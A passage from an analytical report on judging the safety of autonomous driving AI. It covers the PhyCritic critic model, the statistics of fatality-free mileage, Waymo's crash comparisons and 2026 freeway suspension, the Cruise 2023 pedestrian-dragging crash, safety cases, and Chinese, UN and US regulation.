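In *PhyCritic*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with seven billion parameters to judge physical reasoning by choosing the better of two responses to a question about a video or image. The model first answers the question itself and uses its answer as a reference. Training rewards both a correct answer and a correct choice.

PhyCritic chose the better response in 68.0% of 225 pairs, where chance is 50%. The model it was built from scored 51.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.2%. Without the step of first answering the question itself, PhyCritic scored 64.4%. Another model's accuracy on physical reasoning questions rose from 54.3% to 60.8% when PhyCritic picked the best of 32 responses.

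Most of the test concerns robots handling objects, and none of it covers indoor navigation. Judging by the published percentages, the driving part has only 25 pairs. PhyCritic and Gemini 2.5 Pro each got 60% of them right, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 77%. That is too wide to show that either model judges driving better than chance.

PhyCritic's results can't be compared directly with VeriFine's, because PhyCritic chooses the better of two responses while VeriFine scores a single response on five criteria. Choosing between two responses also can't reveal that both are unsafe. PhyCritic needs a human answer for every training question, though not when it is in use. Its labels depend only on which response reached the correct final answer, so a response with good reasoning and a wrong answer always counts as worse.

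A driving example shows why free-form reasoning is hard to judge. A delivery truck has stopped in the left lane, and the question is what the car should do next. The official answer is to continue. One response recommends waiting for the truck to move, in case it has stopped for a good reason, and is labeled the worse response. PhyCritic also rates it worse, after concluding that the truck isn't blocking the car's lane. VeriFine's judge could have given waiting the top score for safety.

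Answering first also makes the judge's judgements depend on its own answer. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this method improves judgements when the judge's answer is right but worsens them when it is wrong, because the judge then penalises correct responses. If PhyCritic had overlooked a pedestrian stepping out from behind the truck, it would probably have preferred the response that also overlooked the pedestrian.

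## What evidence from the road shows about reasoning

Judges and simulators can score a driving model before it carries a passenger. Once a fleet is on public roads, its record of miles and crashes is the most direct measure of how often its driving ends in harm. Crash counts don't show why a car acted as it did, so investigators need the car's internal data to find out.

### Miles without a death

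Suppose a car has the same small chance $\lambda$ of being involved in a death in every mile. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without one is:

$$P(\text{no deaths}) = (1-\lambda)^n \approx e^{-\lambda n}$$

A clean record is convincing only if a car with an unacceptable rate would rarely produce one. For 95% confidence, a car with rate $\lambda$ should have just a 5% chance of getting that far without a death. Setting $e^{-\lambda n}$ to 0.05 and solving for $n$ gives:

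$$n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3.0}{\lambda}$$

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to US rates from 2013. The last two rows of the table use the same formula with the report's injury and crash rates.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
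| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. The death rate has hardly changed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, put it at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*.

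Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars are no deadlier than the average human driver. Showing that their death rate is at most half the human rate would take twice as many miles without a death. A single death would raise the first requirement from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20%.

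### When the software changes

The formula assumes that $\lambda$ stays the same, but developers keep updating their software. Suppose a fleet drives 270 million miles without a death, using ten versions of its software for 27 million miles each. If all ten versions carry the same risk, all the miles count, and the death rate is probably below 1.1 per 100 million miles. If only the latest version's miles count, the limit rises to 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate.

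After a software change, the miles driven on the old version are usually only partial evidence about the new one, and the mileage alone can't show how much of it still applies. Fixing one line of code may leave most of the driving unchanged, but retraining a neural network can change its behaviour even in scenes unrelated to the new training data.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything known about a car except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so the miles should add to the confidence they already had. For example, suppose they are 90% sure that a new version has half the death rate of human drivers, but see a 10% chance that a mistake has given it ten times the human rate. After 27 million miles without a death, that 10% chance falls to 0.7%.

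This makes a short record much more useful for ruling out a disaster, but the record would still hardly distinguish a version with half the human rate from one slightly worse than a human. The result also depends on the initial 90%, which has to come from simulators, track tests and analysis of the design.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

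| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that NHTSA requires every operator of automated vehicles to file. The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ between busy centres and quiet suburbs.

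Waymo raises the human rate of injury crashes because it assumes that 32% of them are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The comparison of crashes that deployed an airbag has no such correction and still shows an 82% reduction, so the correction can't explain most of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

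The size of the benefit depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across its five areas, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles.

An outside study supports the overall direction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that the researchers first had to judge which of the companies' reported crashes were serious enough that police would normally have recorded them. They counted 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68%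 fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but a higher rate in Austin. Waymo's own analysis, which covers a longer period and measures injury crashes instead, shows 84% fewer in Austin.

Waymo acknowledges several limits. The comparison covers only surface streets, can't adjust for time of day, and mostly pools all software versions. Its human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver. Waymo considers its mileage too low to test deaths separately. Its total is close to the threshold of 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only to a record with no deaths, and it is based on a national rate that includes freeways and country roads.

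Waymo's cars were in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with the 93 predicted by the benchmark. This is strong evidence that they handle pedestrians well. But a crash rate doesn't show whether the cars are better at forecasting who will step out, or whether they drive more slowly, see further or brake sooner.

### The freeway suspension of November 2026

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and that a separate incident on Highway 280 involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to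 pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. The DMV called the repeated entries into work zones an imminent hazard. Similar incidents on 18 May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets.

The suspension is consistent with the crash figures. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone doesn't add to a count of injuries, even though it puts the workers there at risk.

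Several different failures could put a car inside a closure, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Possible failure | What the car's data would show |
|---|---|
| Spatial | It missed the cones or barriers, or placed them beside its lane instead of across it |
| Causal | It located them correctly but didn't infer that they closed the lane |
| Safety | It recognised the closure but continued, perhaps because stopping on a freeway is also dangerous |
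| Outside the driving model | A map, route or remote instruction directed it through |

The public accounts don't include the data needed to choose between these. They give the places and the outcome, but not what the cars detected, what they predicted the patrol cars would do, or whether remote staff were involved. They also don't establish whether the cars in May and November ran the same software.

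Three cars entering the same closure suggests a shared weakness more than a faulty sensor on one vehicle. But it is weaker evidence than three independent failures would be, because the cars probably had similar software and faced the same layout. The traffic break looks more like a problem with causal reasoning, since the patrol cars would have been large and visible and the hard part was understanding why they were driving that way, but this is a guess without the logs. The roadworks in Fail2Drive showed that such mistakes can happen even when perception is good.

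### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is much better documented. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise commissioned an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which included a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise (2024) filed the report with California's Public Utilities Commission. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the report's timelines into one. The table gives times in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

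| Time | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal | 9 km/h |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's | 22 km/h |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 28 km/h |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car's tracking of her becomes intermittent | 28 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in its lane, 6.5 metres ahead of the point of impact | 30 km/h |
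| −0.25 | It begins to brake and steer | 31 km/h |
| 0 | It hits her, and its software records a side impact | 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | It stops, with her underneath | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over | Up to 12 km/h |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The collision software's spatial error was placing the pedestrian beside the car when she was in front of it. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors it relied on could detect only her raised leg. The car's response depended on her position. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but for a side impact it was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane. Recognising her as a pedestrian would not have helped, because the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a person.

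The car was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane labelled wrongly, so the software didn't accept its position as a place to stop. Exponent calls the side-impact finding the root cause of the movement and the map a contributing factor. Both seem to have been necessary by the test used earlier for the red light, since the car would probably have stayed where it was if either the finding or the map had been right.

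The car's software also missed causal connections. Before the first collision, its predictions for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with the two colliding, but it checked only whether either would cross the car's path. Afterwards, a wheel spun because the pedestrian's body was resisting the car's movement. The software detected a loss of traction and eventually stopped the car because of it, but did not infer that someone was trapped. Koopman notes that without this stop, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

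The most serious safety error was setting off again a twentieth of a second after stopping, before Cruise's remote staff could assess the scene. This would have been an error even if the impact had been from the side, because the software had registered a collision with something it treated as a person and had no reliable position for that person. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have stopped to investigate.

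Koopman also identifies an earlier safety error. The car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react to anything unexpected. Koopman argues that accelerating broke a California rule requiring drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

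Whether the car could have avoided hitting her is disputed. Exponent suggests in its summary that the impact may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the first collision. But it also calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have been enough, and the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that. A human driver would probably have needed two to three seconds to react at night and about another second to brake, so would probably have hit her too.

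If the car had written a reasoning trace, it might have been "side impact, so pull over to clear the lane". That trace would have been false, but it would have matched the manoeuvre and could have been perfectly faithful to the process behind it. A check for consistency or faithfulness alone would therefore have passed it.

Investigators could separate these errors because the car had stored its object tracks, its predictions and the type of collision it had inferred. The public version of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports put Cruise in the best light. Access to the data also depended on the company. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials the next day, according to Quinn Emanuel, but Cruise relied on a video to show officials the dragging and didn't point it out. The DMV suspended Cruise's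 driverless permits three weeks later.

### Safety cases

Miles accumulate slowly, and crashes come too late to inform the decision to deploy a system, so developers also prepare a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a broad claim, such as the absence of unreasonable risk, into narrower claims that tests can support. Waymo says it uses its safety case to decide whether a system is ready for the road, and the crash record to check that decision afterwards.

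One of the narrower claims about the Cruise car might have been that it never moves while a person could be underneath. The table shows the support that claim would have needed.

| Supporting claim | Possible evidence | What happened in the crash |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects that it has hit something | Impact tests at various speeds | It did |
| It locates the person, even close to the bumper | Tests with dummies in the sensors' blind spots | It placed her at the side |
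| It stays still if the person's position is uncertain | Simulated runs in which tracking fails | It drove off |
| A map error can't trigger a dangerous movement | Runs with deliberately mislabelled lanes | The map error contributed |

A safety case can't cover a situation that its claims leave out, just as a judge can't penalise a fault that its rubric leaves out. Koopman quotes Cruise staff who later described the sequence of events as an "insane hypothetical". Developers who think of a situation that way are unlikely to write a claim about it.

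How much a safety case needs to cover reasoning depends on how the design uses the model's reasoning. If developers rely only on what the car does, they can support their claims with matched runs and road data. If they also rely on the reasoning trace, for example by letting a monitor stop the car when the trace mentions a danger, they also need evidence that the trace is accurate and that it influences, or at least predicts, the car's action.

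### What regulators require

China has the most explicit new rules. China published GB 44721-2026 on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. The standard applies to passenger and goods vehicles that drive themselves under certain conditions, with or without a person ready to take over.

*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, describes three layers of requirements. Manufacturers need a safety management system and a safety file containing their case that the vehicle is safe. The vehicle must be at least as safe as one with a qualified and attentive driver. Inspectors review the file and confirm the results with tests on a track, on the road and in simulation.

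The standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024. Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024) includes the older standard's rule that a vehicle must stop when it detects a collision, unless the manufacturer states otherwise. The Cruise car did stop, but the danger came when it moved again, so a rule about behaviour needs to specify how long the car must wait and what it must establish before moving.

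The United Nations has two regulations for automated driving systems, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. The guide reports that a UN working party adopted a shared document on how to interpret them in September 2026. It also reports that China's industry ministry considers the core technical requirements of Regulation No. 26 to be part of the Chinese standard. In November, China, the European Union, the United States and four other countries proposed further work on both regulations, with final draft amendments due by January 2029.

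US regulators used crash reports, recalls and permits in the Waymo and Cruise cases. NHTSA's summary of its Cruise investigation records a recall of 950 vehicles whose collision-detection software could make them pull over when they should have stayed still. California's DMV required Waymo to take effective corrective action before regaining permission to drive on freeways.

None of these accounts mentions a requirement for evidence about a model's reasoning, as distinct from its behaviour and the manufacturer's safety process. They are summaries and case records, so the full legal texts may still contain one. A safety file could also include such evidence where no rule requires it. The closest development is a set of six Chinese drafts, published for comment on 10 November 2026, on developing and testing end-to-end driving models and on the risks of AI in vehicles. They would be non-binding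 guidance.

China also requires automated vehicles to record operating data, and its Supreme People's Court confirmed in September 2026 that courts may order companies to hand over complete records after a crash. Such data can help investigators reconstruct a decision, but how much it helps depends on the system's design. In its recall, Cruise could name the component that misread the collision. A single network that goes from camera images to a path may have no such component. If its reasoning trace also does not reflect how it chose the path, investigators may have only the images and the vehicle's movement.

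### Delivery robots and other small vehicles

There is less public incident data for delivery robots than for robotaxis, and it is harder to compare the robots meaningfully with human couriers. Police reports provide a human benchmark for cars, but few people file a report when a courier on foot bumps into someone.

Without a benchmark, a city could set its own limit. If it accepted at most one person knocked over per 100,000 kilometres, an operator would need about 300,000 kilometres without such an event to show with 95% confidence that its robots met the limit. Fifty robots each covering 20 kilometres a day would take 300 days, if their software stayed essentially the same. They would also need to detect every fall, since a robot that missed one would appear to have a clean record.

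Some Chinese cities have begun to regulate these machines separately. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* describes rules in Shenzhen's Longgang district for delivery, retail and security-patrol vehicles. The rules cover remote supervision, testing before pilot use and crash handling. Yantai's rules for low-speed driverless vehicles also require operators to preserve crash data. Those data should include the robot's estimates of where nearby people were before and after an impact. A robot that automatically backs away after a bump could repeat the Cruise car's mistake if the person has fallen behind it.
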